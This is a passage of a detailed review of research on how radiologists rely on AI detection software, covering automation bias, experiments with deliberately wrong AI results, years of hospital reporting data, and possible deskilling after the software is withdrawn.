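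The study can't show how well this worked, because the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes. The radiologist who added two nodules to his findings may have caught an early cancer or sent a healthy person for needless scans. The breast radiologists may have missed cancers by ignoring their tool, or saved time without harming patients. Lebovitz and colleagues describe one patient whose mammogram had worried a radiologist, although the software had marked nothing. A week later, after more imaging, a second radiologist judged the spot benign. Relying on the software might have spared the patient that visit, but without longer follow-up nobody could be sure the spot was harmless.

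The researchers also did not count how often the chest radiologists changed their reports or how often the radiologists and the software both found nothing. Finding out whether the relief was justified would require following the patients in whom both found nothing until any missed cancer had time to appear. Testing whether the relief also makes radiologists search less carefully would require experiments in which the software fails to mark a known cancer.

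## When the software misses a nodule and the radiologist misses it too

In several experiments, most of them on chest X-rays or mammograms, the software leaves a known cancer unmarked. Researchers compare how often readers find the cancer with and without the software, because a miss alone doesn't show that the software contributed to it. *A Systematic Review* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which radiologists found 68 nodules that the AI missed, while both missed the nodules of another 89 patients. Using the AI would not have made things worse for those 89 patients, but it could have harmed the patients with the 68 nodules if its output had led the radiologists to miss them too.

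### Withdrawn findings and weaker searches

When software misses a nodule, it can lead a radiologist to miss it too, either by making her withdraw a finding or by making her search less carefully. Suppose she records a faint 6-mm spot near the hilum on her first reading. She opens the software's output, sees no mark on the spot, decides it must be a vessel and deletes it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, uses the term "negative consultation" for cases where wrong output overrides a correct first judgment.

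A radiologist who knows that the software will check the scan after her may search less carefully, scrolling faster or skipping a second pass through the upper lungs, and never see the nodule. If the software doesn't mark it either, nothing prompts her to look again.

Using the software as a second reader can keep a radiologist from dropping a finding because the software didn't mark it, but only if she may add findings after seeing the marks and may not delete one merely because it is unmarked. In concurrent reading, she can dismiss an unmarked spot before recording it, and nobody will know that she saw it. Second reading doesn't prevent her from searching less carefully, because she knows the marks will follow. But she can't relax only on the scans where the software has marked nothing, since she doesn't yet know which scans those are.

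In the earlier example, the radiologist found 80 of 100 nodules alone and had 89 after the second reading. The software did not mark seven of the original 80, so she might have withdrawn them. Withdrawing a third of the seven would leave her with about 87 nodules, and withdrawing all of them would leave 82.

Suppose instead that she deletes nothing but searches less carefully and finds only 75 nodules at first. If the software marks the five she now misses as reliably as it marks the others she normally finds, and she accepts three-quarters of those marks, she recovers three or four of them and again finishes with about 87. In all these cases, she still finds more than the 80 she would have found alone. A study that reports only overall sensitivity can therefore show a benefit even though radiologists are missing nodules they would otherwise have found.

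De Boo's experiment on chest X-rays gives some direct evidence that readers withdraw findings during second reading. Most of the small gain in sensitivity disappeared once the researchers counted the findings that readers had deleted, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Chest X-rays with deliberately wrong results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half showed a lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT.

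The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the X-ray, and the experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. The radiologists believed each of these sessions used a different AI program, but the researchers had chosen all the results. They made 78 correct and 12 wrong, labeling four X-rays with cancer as normal and eight clear ones as abnormal.

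The researchers told the radiologists in two of the three AI sessions that the results would be kept on file, and in the third that they would be deleted. In one of the two sessions with results kept on file, the radiologists also saw a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an X-ray as abnormal. One radiologist partly saw through the deception, so the analysis covers only the other five.

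| Error when the AI was wrong | No AI | Kept on file, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept on file, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Recommended CT for a clear X-ray that the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers. When the AI labeled the cancers normal, the radiologists missed them between a fifth and a third of the time, a statistically significant increase in all three sessions. When the AI's results were correct, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

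There is weaker evidence that keeping results on file matters. Without boxes, the radiologists recommended more unnecessary CTs when they thought the results would stay on file (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers (33.0% versus 26.7%), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). It amounts to about one reading, since five readers and four cancers give only 20 readings per session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems safer when disagreements are on record. A real patient's file might have a stronger effect, since these radiologists knew that nobody could sue them.

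In the session with boxes, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI called normal, even though no boxes appeared on those cancers. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left the radiologists with more attention for the X-rays without them. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

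The researchers wrote the wrong AI results for cases that radiologists were likely to get right. They argue that this made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, because a radiologist is harder to mislead about a clear case. But it also makes the experiment less like daily work, because real software tends to miss nodules that radiologists also find difficult, as Hendrix and colleagues found on CT.

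The experiment can't show whether radiologists dropped a finding after seeing the AI's result or searched less carefully because they had it. They received the result along with the X-ray, so there is no record of their judgment just before they saw it. The same problem affects a 2004 mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that Bernstein's team cites. When the software missed a cancer, readers using the software recognized it 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group reading without the software.

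### An experienced radiologist changes a correct reading

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Seoul, compared readers' responses to a good AI and a poor one. Twenty chest radiologists and ten residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. In a second session, one group read the X-rays with a high-accuracy AI and the other with a low-accuracy AI. The readers did not know that there were two AIs.

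The Radiological Society of North America's press release *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) reports that the poorer of two AIs was trained on only a tenth of the training data. It found 92% of the easy cancers but only 50% of those of intermediate difficulty, compared with 93% for the better AI. Readers using the better AI raised their sensitivity from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%, while those using the poorer AI did not improve.

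Readers changed their original reading to follow the better AI in 67% of 334 cases and the poorer one in 59% of 386 cases. They were somewhat more sceptical of the poorer AI but still followed it more often than not. The average for readers using the poorer AI stayed flat, but following it may have led them to catch some cancers and miss others.

RSNA describes the case of a 65-year-old man with a 3-cm invasive adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, in his right upper lung. In the first session, a chest radiologist with 17 years of experience marked the mass as cancer. In the second session, the less accurate AI classified the X-ray as normal, and so did the radiologist.

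Radiologists can give different answers about the same image even without AI, so the software may not have caused this apparent withdrawal. The radiologist also read the image afresh in the second session, and may have overlooked the mass rather than consciously rejected it.

Another radiologist, with 16 years of experience, called an X-ray normal in the first session although it showed a 6.8-cm cancer overlapping the diaphragm. The better AI flagged the cancer, and the radiologist then marked it correctly. A rule allowing readers to add findings but not to delete ones the AI had not marked would have preserved both correct answers. But it would also preserve false findings, and the rise in specificity with the better AI suggests that readers sometimes withdrew a finding for good reason.

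### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

A mammography experiment published in July 2026 found a larger loss among experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It had made false marks in 14 normal cases and correctly marked nothing in the other six.

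Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% (ten) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI on normal cases where it had made false marks. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram without the AI. Only two did so with it, although the AI had put three false marks on the images.

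Readers may have learned to reject weak marks but taken the absence of a mark as evidence that a spot was harmless. They may also have become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so it could explain part of both results. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

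The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

But that difference seems too small to explain the whole loss. Over 25 seconds, it amounts to 11 fixations instead of about 12, while the number of these cancers that readers found fell by nearly half. Readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and decided not to act on them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments that support this. Participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place, although not in every experiment.

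Hall also reports that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because a reader who sees no marks doesn't know whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the absence of marks weakens her search, it should do so in both situations. But the experiment included only six normal cases that the AI left unmarked, so it was unlikely to detect a weaker search in those cases.

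### Three radiologists reading for nodules

An eye-tracking experiment on nodules shows how much individual radiologists can differ. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a nodule or a larger mass. The radiologists first read the X-rays with boxes marking possible nodules and masses visible from the start, then read them without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers told them that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but had actually arranged the boxes themselves and left 24 of the 120 nodules and masses unmarked.

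The counts below follow from the percentages that the researchers reported.

| | Radiologist 1 (11 years' experience) | Radiologist 2 (5 years) | Radiologist 3 (1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 marked nodules: found without boxes | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| 96 marked nodules: found with boxes | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| 24 unmarked nodules: found without boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| 24 unmarked nodules: found with boxes | 17 | 2 | 13 |
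| Overall sensitivity without boxes | 67.5% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| Overall sensitivity with boxes | 80.8% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the unmarked nodules without boxes but only two with them. This loss barely shows in overall sensitivity, because the same radiologist found 16 more of the marked nodules with the boxes on. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules when the boxes were on.

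Some inconsistency between readings is normal. The three radiologists together failed to report ten of the 207 correctly marked nodules that they had found without boxes, or about 5%. Radiologist 2 failed to report a far larger share of the unmarked ones.

Radiologist 2's answers matched the boxes on about 95% of the X-rays. This radiologist also read the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds on X-rays with correctly marked nodules, and looked over only about half of the lung area. Speed can't fully explain the agreement, though, because Radiologist 2 read even faster without the boxes and still found most of the nodules that the boxes had left out. Apparently, this radiologist mostly accepted the boxes as correct.

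On X-rays with correct boxes, the radiologists looked at more of the lungs than they did without boxes and spent about five seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues limited their main eye-tracking analysis to these cases, so that analysis doesn't show how the radiologists searched when the boxes missed a nodule. The session with boxes also came first, and unfamiliarity with the task could have slowed them down.

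Radiologists can look at less of an image without becoming less accurate. In a mammography experiment by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists using AI looked longer at the cancers and covered less of the breast. RSNA reports that the 12 radiologists, who read examinations from 150 women, were more accurate overall with AI, with no evidence of a change in mean sensitivity. A narrower search can work well when the AI marks most cancers, but the average doesn't show whether radiologists still find the few it misses.

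### Whether a coming check weakens the first search

In the experiments by Bernstein, Taib and Matsumoto, readers had the software's output while they were reading. Studies of how people search when they expect to see the software's marks afterwards have mainly tested people without medical training.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 people to look for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in 100 artificial images, once without software and once with software as a second reader, whose marks appeared after an unaided search. Participants looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks would follow, so they seemed to treat the software as a safety net.

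However, participants found the targets that the software left unmarked about as often in both conditions. They may have skipped only areas that mattered little, or the drop in detection may have been too small for this experiment to measure. The result supports the idea that people search less thoroughly at first when they expect a later check, but not that this causes more omission errors.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two reading orders. Twenty untrained participants searched 1,000 mammograms with marks visible from the start and 1,000 in the second-reader order. One in ten contained a cancer, which the researcher had copied into a normal mammogram. Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start and 21% in the second-reader order.

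The improvement came from cases where the software had marked the wrong place. When it had marked nothing, the reading order made no significant difference. Second reading seems to keep a wrong mark from distracting people during their first search, but this experiment gives no evidence that it helps when the software misses a cancer and marks nothing.

Even some of the improvement on wrongly marked cancers may not be real. Participants only had to say whether a mammogram contained a cancer, without pointing to it. A participant who overlooked the cancer, saw a mark elsewhere and changed the answer to "yes" would count as having found it. Kunar acknowledges this limitation. Participants took only about half a second to answer the second time, which left little time to find a cancer elsewhere. The experiment also had no condition without software, so it can't show whether expecting the marks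 made the first search worse.

A weaker search could matter more on CT than on a flat image. According to Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists in the 2014 eye-tracking experiment on unaided CT reading spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds on each scan. They rarely found a nodule out of the corner of the eye, as all but two of their 992 correct detections were close to a point where they had looked.

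Rubin (2014) reports in *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* that individual radiologists found between 30% and 73% of the nodules. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more (a correlation of 0.62). But they may also have been better at recognizing nodules, so this doesn't prove that a given radiologist would find fewer by searching less.

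Search technique also matters. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes a CT experiment that distinguished "scanners" from "drillers". Scanners search a whole slice before moving to the next. Drillers keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then move to another part. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but they also tended to have more experience with chest CT. A radiologist who expects help from software might shorten her search by skipping a part of the lung, and only the software could then catch a nodule there.

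### Novices and experts

Experience protected readers in some experiments but not in others. In a 2023 mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the moderately experienced readers did almost as badly as the inexperienced, with their accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured how far radiologists followed wrong advice in general, rather than missed findings in particular.

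In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, wrong AI risk estimates made early-stage residents less accurate but had little effect on advanced residents. Across all residents, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84.0% to 67.3% when the estimate was wrong.

Lee and colleagues did not find that readers' attitudes to AI, experience with it or scores on a test of perseverance predicted how accurate they were with AI on chest X-rays. Accuracy depended on whether the first reading was correct, whether the AI was correct, which AI the reader had and how difficult the case was. In Matsumoto's experiment, the radiologist with one year of experience lost none of the advantage on unmarked nodules, while the one with five years lost nearly all of it.

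Expertise may help more with false marks than with missing ones. An expert can examine a marked spot and use what she knows about normal anatomy to reject a false mark, but when the software misses a nodule, she has no marked spot to examine. In the brain-scan experiment described earlier, false marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Taib's experienced readers rejected more false findings with the AI but missed more of the cancers it had not marked.

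This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments used different images and software. A novice's sensitivity also has less room to fall when the software misses a difficult nodule, since she might not have found it alone. A small fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that she relies on the software less than an expert does.

### From test sets to daily CT reading

Software fails far less often in daily work than in some of these experiments. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* used software on the CT scans of 990 Swedish women at high risk. The software missed a positive or intermediate finding in 23 cases, or 2.3%, but none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study. In Taib's experiment, the AI missed a cancer in 23% of cases. Even if radiologists were just as susceptible in practice, they would have far fewer chances to make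 this error.

But cancers are also much rarer in daily work, which could make it more dangerous when the software fails to mark one. Kunar cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Half of the X-rays in the experiments by Bernstein and Lee showed cancer, so those readers had good reason to keep looking.

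Withdrawal may be less common on CT than on X-rays because the radiologist can scroll through a doubtful spot and check it. The chest radiologists at Urbanside went back to the scan when they disagreed with the software. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in a CT experiment on lung cancer screening, whereas they are the most common errors on chest X-rays. Leaving a spot unmarked is also a weaker signal than calling the entire X-ray normal, as Bernstein's AI did. Weaker search may be the greater danger on CT because there is so much more to look through.

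The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. A radiologist with a long queue might rely more on software to save effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites some experiments in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less.

None of these experiments tested radiologists who read the CT scan first and then saw the software's marks, with some nodules deliberately left unmarked. To find out whether radiologists would delete correct findings or search less carefully, researchers would need to record the first reading, track the radiologists' eyes, and compare the same radiologists when they expected the software to check their reading and when they did not.

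The radiologists would also need time to get used to the software. Taib's readers had little experience with AI, and Bernstein's believed they were using a different program in each session. A radiologist who uses the same program every day may learn which nodules it tends to miss and search for them more carefully, but she may also see so few misses that she stops expecting them.

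## What years of use do to reading habits and unaided detection

The experiments on missed findings lasted a few reading sessions, but a radiologist may use the same software for years. Hospital records can show how her reports change over that time. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because patients, staff and software change too, and usually nobody has independently established which scans contain nodules.

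### Three years of corrected reports in Beijing

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, compared reports on 12,889 patients from before and after two Beijing hospitals introduced nodule software, Beijing Anzhen Hospital in January 2019 and Tsinghua Changgung Hospital in June 2021. At both, a junior radiologist drafts the report and a senior radiologist corrects it. The researchers treated the senior's version as the truth, so a nodule the senior added to a report that had none counted as a miss by the junior, and a nodule finding the senior removed counted as a false positive.

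The table shows the results at Anzhen, which had the longer follow-up. The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages.

| Anzhen Hospital | Before software | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 1,606 | 1,608 | 1,608 | 1,628 |
| Nodule in the final report | 39.3% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| Missed by the junior, among patients with a nodule | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
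| False positive by the junior, among patients without one | 2.4% | 7.4% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Junior and senior agreed | 95.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Reports where the senior added a nodule | 53 | 62 | 39 | 37 |
| Reports where the senior removed a nodule | 23 | 54 | 96 | 62 |

The share of patients with a reported nodule jumped in the first year and then hardly changed. The juniors' misses fell by half over the three years. Their false positives rose more than fivefold by the second year, then fell but stayed at over three times the original level. A peak that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Before the software arrived, most of the seniors' corrections added a nodule, but in the second year the seniors removed 96 nodules and added only 39.

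The Changgung study had less than a year of follow-up, and its results were less striking. The share of patients with a reported nodule rose from 46.2% to 53.5%, while junior radiologists' misses (11.0% and 11.3%) and false positives (3.0% and 3.7%) stayed about the same.

A change in patients doesn't obviously explain the jump at Anzhen. The share aged 55 or over fell from 69% to 59%, which should have lowered the number of nodules. The researchers also found that seniors corrected other lung findings that the software was not there to detect, such as patchy shadows, about as often as before.

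### The standard changed along with the reports

The main weakness of the study is that the seniors could see the software's output too. An error appears in the data only when the junior and the senior disagree. If the software marks a vessel, the junior reports it as a nodule and the senior leaves it in, the researchers would count a correct detection. If the software misses a nodule and both radiologists overlook it, the researchers would count the scan as correctly read.

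Misses may therefore have fallen because the juniors found more nodules with the software's help, or because the two radiologists were looking at the same marks and so agreed more often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have influenced the seniors, but their data can't show by how much.

The rise in false positives is more convincing, because the seniors saw the same marks and still removed more findings. But some of the findings they removed may have been real nodules they thought too small to report, rather than vessels. The researchers suggest that radiologists' differing attitudes to tiny nodules affected the results.

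The standard for counting nodules also changed between the two periods. If neither radiologist mentioned a 3-mm nodule in 2018, the researchers counted that patient as having none. In 2021, the software would probably have marked a similar nodule, and the senior radiologist might have kept it in the report. The 16-point rise in reported nodules could come from better detection, from a lower threshold for reporting, or from false marks that both radiologists accepted.

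Agreement fell in the second year and rose in the third, but never returned to its level before the software. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' description of the later years as a steady improvement in accuracy. The trend in how often seniors corrected the juniors' nodule findings was not statistically significant.

### Faster drafting at one hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same hospitals, measured the minutes between a junior radiologist loading the images and submitting the draft report. It covered 185,044 CT reports, of which 78,701 were on chest scans. The rest were on the head, abdomen and other parts of the body, where the nodule software played no role. The same 74 radiologists wrote both kinds of report, so the researchers could compare the change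 in drafting time for chest reports with the change for the others.

| Average drafting time in minutes, adjusted | Before software | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

By their second year with the software, the radiologists at Anzhen were drafting chest reports 28% faster than before, while their drafting time for other reports had not changed. At Changgung, chest reports took longer in the first year, but the increase relative to other scans was not significant.

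The pooled increase of 0.86 minutes in drafting time for the two hospitals is misleading, because much of it probably comes from a change in where the reports were written. Before the software was introduced, 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung, where drafting was quick. Afterwards, 75% came from Anzhen, where it had always been slower.

Faster drafting could be a sign of growing reliance, since a radiologist who accepts marks without scrolling through them, or who searches the unmarked lung less thoroughly, will finish sooner. The researchers suggest that growing confidence in the software reduced the need to keep checking its results. That would be greater reliance, though not necessarily too much. A radiologist who has learned that the software is rarely wrong about a certain kind of nodule can reasonably spend less time checking those marks.

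But the software also measured the nodules and generated text for the report. A radiologist who searched every scan as carefully as before could save two or three minutes because she no longer had to measure and type. The researchers timed the whole task, so they can't separate the time spent searching from the time spent writing.

The accuracy study doesn't settle the matter either. The juniors' false positives at Anzhen peaked in the second year and then fell. The peak would fit with their accepting marks more quickly, but neither study linked the time spent on a report to the errors in it. The time saving took a while to appear, so it doesn't conflict with the Seoul trial, in which Yee reported no significant change in reading time over a few months.

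### Blood clots in the lung: a comparison over five years

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed disagreements between radiologists and software for longer, but for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Radiologists look for these clots on CT scans taken after an injection of dye. The study covered 117,063 such scans, read by 389 radiologists in an American hospital system. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. It classified each scan as showing a clot or not, moved the positive ones to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

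In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year, they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the cases where the software found none.

Radiologists varied widely around these averages. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. Among the most sceptical, at the 95th percentile, it fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later returned to more independent judgment.

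That rebound is weak evidence that radiologists changed their minds. The researchers recalculated the percentiles each year, so the sceptics in year five may not be the same people as in year two. Some radiologists also read very few of these scans, and someone who received two flags in a year and rejected one would have a rejection rate of 50%.

### Learning, better software, liability or automation bias

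Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in rejections: radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, they came to defer to the software too readily, or they worried about liability. The software may also have improved. All four explanations could also apply to the nodule reports in Beijing.

Some evidence supports learning. When a radiologist had rejected a flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases. Some of the early rejections were therefore probably mistakes, and accepting more flags would have corrected them. However, this figure probably comes from only a few dozen patients. Their doctors presumably ordered the second scan because they were still worried, and a new clot could have formed between scans. Learning would also fit interviews in which radiologists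 in Thailand described coming to know their software's usual errors.

The number of diagnoses suggests that the software improved. Over the whole period, it flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share had stayed the same each year, rejecting 12% of the flags instead of 30% would have added almost two diagnoses per 100 scans. But radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the software and 10.3% afterwards, with no discernible change over time. The software may have made fewer false flags, leaving less to reject. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that its core functions stayed consistent while its interface improved. The monthly diagnosis rate also ranged from 7% to 14%, which could hide a modest rise.

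The software at Anzhen in Beijing came from Yitu. Another company, Deepwise, integrated that software into its own framework in 2021, around the time the juniors' false positives fell from their peak. The 2026 study describes the workflow and interface as unchanged and reports no change of vendor. Neither study tested the software's accuracy from year to year, so improvements to the software could explain some of what looks like better judgment.

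Fear of lawsuits could explain the pattern in the clot study even if radiologists' beliefs didn't change. A rejected flag stays on record, and the mock-juror experiments suggest that it could count against the radiologist later. Diagnosing a clot that the software didn't flag carries less of that risk. Fear of lawsuits would therefore make radiologists reject fewer flags and have little effect on how often they diagnosed unflagged clots, which matches the study's results. However, diagnoses of unflagged clots were already rare, so they had little room to fall.

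Automation bias is the hardest explanation to test. It would lead radiologists to accept wrong flags as well as right ones, whereas learning to use the software well would mainly lead them to reject fewer right ones. To distinguish the two, researchers need an independent diagnosis for each flagged scan. The clot study compared radiologists with the software, so agreement doesn't show that either was correct.

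Radiologists who rarely looked at the software's evidence rejected its flags about as often as those who looked most. The researchers counted how often each radiologist hovered over the image that had triggered the alert. The least engaged quarter did so for 8% of flags and the most engaged for 45%, yet both groups rejected about 19%. Those in the third quarter, who hovered over 26%, rejected only 9%. This is evidence against the simplest version of automation bias, in which people accept a flag because they can't be bothered to check it. The least engaged radiologists may simply have relied on their own reading of the scan.

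### Three radiologists stop using the software

None of these studies shows what radiologists can find without the software after years of using it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*. Three senior general radiologists had reported on 980 chest CT scans before they had ever used AI for chest CT. They then used nodule software routinely for about 26 months. Each radiologist reread his or her own scans without the software when they stopped using it, and again after three months of working without it.

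| Reading of the same 980 scans | Scans with at least one reported nodule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports, before any AI | 370 | 37.8% |
| Just after stopping, following 26 months of use | 260 | 26.5% |
| After three months without AI | 423 | 43.2% |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of reporting a nodule just after radiologists stopped using the AI were about 40% lower than in the original reports. Three months later, they were 25% higher than in the original reports. Most of the change involved scans where the largest reported nodule was 5 mm or less. Wu and colleagues warn that patients may be more vulnerable when the software breaks down or a department changes its workflow.

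The obvious interpretation is that the radiologists lost some of their skill and then regained it, and the study offers some support for this. The same radiologists read the same scans each time, so differences between patients can't explain the results. The fall was also large, as they reported a nodule on 110 fewer scans.

### Whether the radiologists lost skill

Nobody established which of the 980 scans contained nodules, so the fall of 110 in scans with a reported nodule could reflect overlooked nodules, vessels that the radiologists had wrongly reported as nodules the first time, or both. The fall is also a net figure. For example, the radiologists could have dropped the finding on 150 scans and added one on 40 others.

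The reading conditions also changed. The original reports were for real patients, and a radiologist writing one would normally know why the patient needed the scan. For the study, the radiologists had only the images, and no patient depended on what they wrote. They may have searched less carefully or left out findings they would have put in a real report.

This could account for much of the fall between the first and second readings, but not for the rise between the second and third, because the radiologists did both later readings for the study, using only the images. The rise is therefore more informative. Something changed in the three months between those two readings that led the same radiologists to report a nodule on 163 more of the same scans.

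The radiologists may have changed their minds about which nodules were worth reporting. Suppose 150 of the original 370 scans had no nodule larger than 5 mm. If the radiologists later saw all of those nodules but left out 110 of them as unimportant, the total would drop to 260 even though they had overlooked nothing. After more than two years of using software that marked every small dot, they might have learned that most small dots don't matter. Once the software was gone, they may have become more cautious and begun to report small nodules again. The change was mostly in nodules of 5 mm or less, which fits this explanation but fits a less effective search equally well, because those nodules are also the easiest to overlook.

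The final rate of 43.2% is hard to explain as a simple recovery of lost skill, which should have returned the radiologists to about 37.8%. Practice may have helped, because they had read the same scans about three months earlier. They may also have learned from the software to notice smaller nodules, and applied this once they were again searching the whole lung themselves. Or they may have reported more false findings. A control group that had never used AI and read the same scans three times would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition.

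The results suggest a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Radiologists who could no longer recognise a 4-mm nodule would be unlikely to relearn it within three months and end up reporting more than before, but those who had got used to scrolling quickly because marks would follow could return to a slower search within weeks. In the safety-net experiment, people searched less when they expected marks later. The radiologists here knew that no marks were coming, so if they did search less, they had carried the habit over from their daily work.

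Even a temporary change of habit could harm patients if the software fails for a day. The amount of harm depends on how many of the unreported nodules were real and how many would have become cancers. Most were too small to be an immediate concern. The result also comes from only three radiologists, so one with an unusual reaction could have produced much of the change, even though the 980 scans make the estimates look precise.

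### The same question in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, a different task. An endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while software marks possible ones on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they performed without it.

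The two groups were made up of different patients, unlike in the nodule study. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the groups probably remained after statistical adjustment, and notes that the researchers had no record of how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with the software on. Such software usually raises detection, so the low figure suggests the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that trials overstate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

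By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that endoscopists' unaided detection did not deteriorate in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which included more than 4,700 matched examinations. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of clinicians' unaided performance after using AI, found direct evidence of a decline only in the Polish study. The nodule study adds a second case, with better-matched scans but far fewer doctors.

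### Trainees who learn with the software on

Trainees who learn with AI may never form the reading habits that experienced radiologists can lose. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling". If software does the difficult part of a reading from the start, trainees get fewer chances to struggle with hard cases, make mistakes and find out why they were wrong. She suggests letting them read each image alone before they see the AI's assessment, which makes the AI a second reader.

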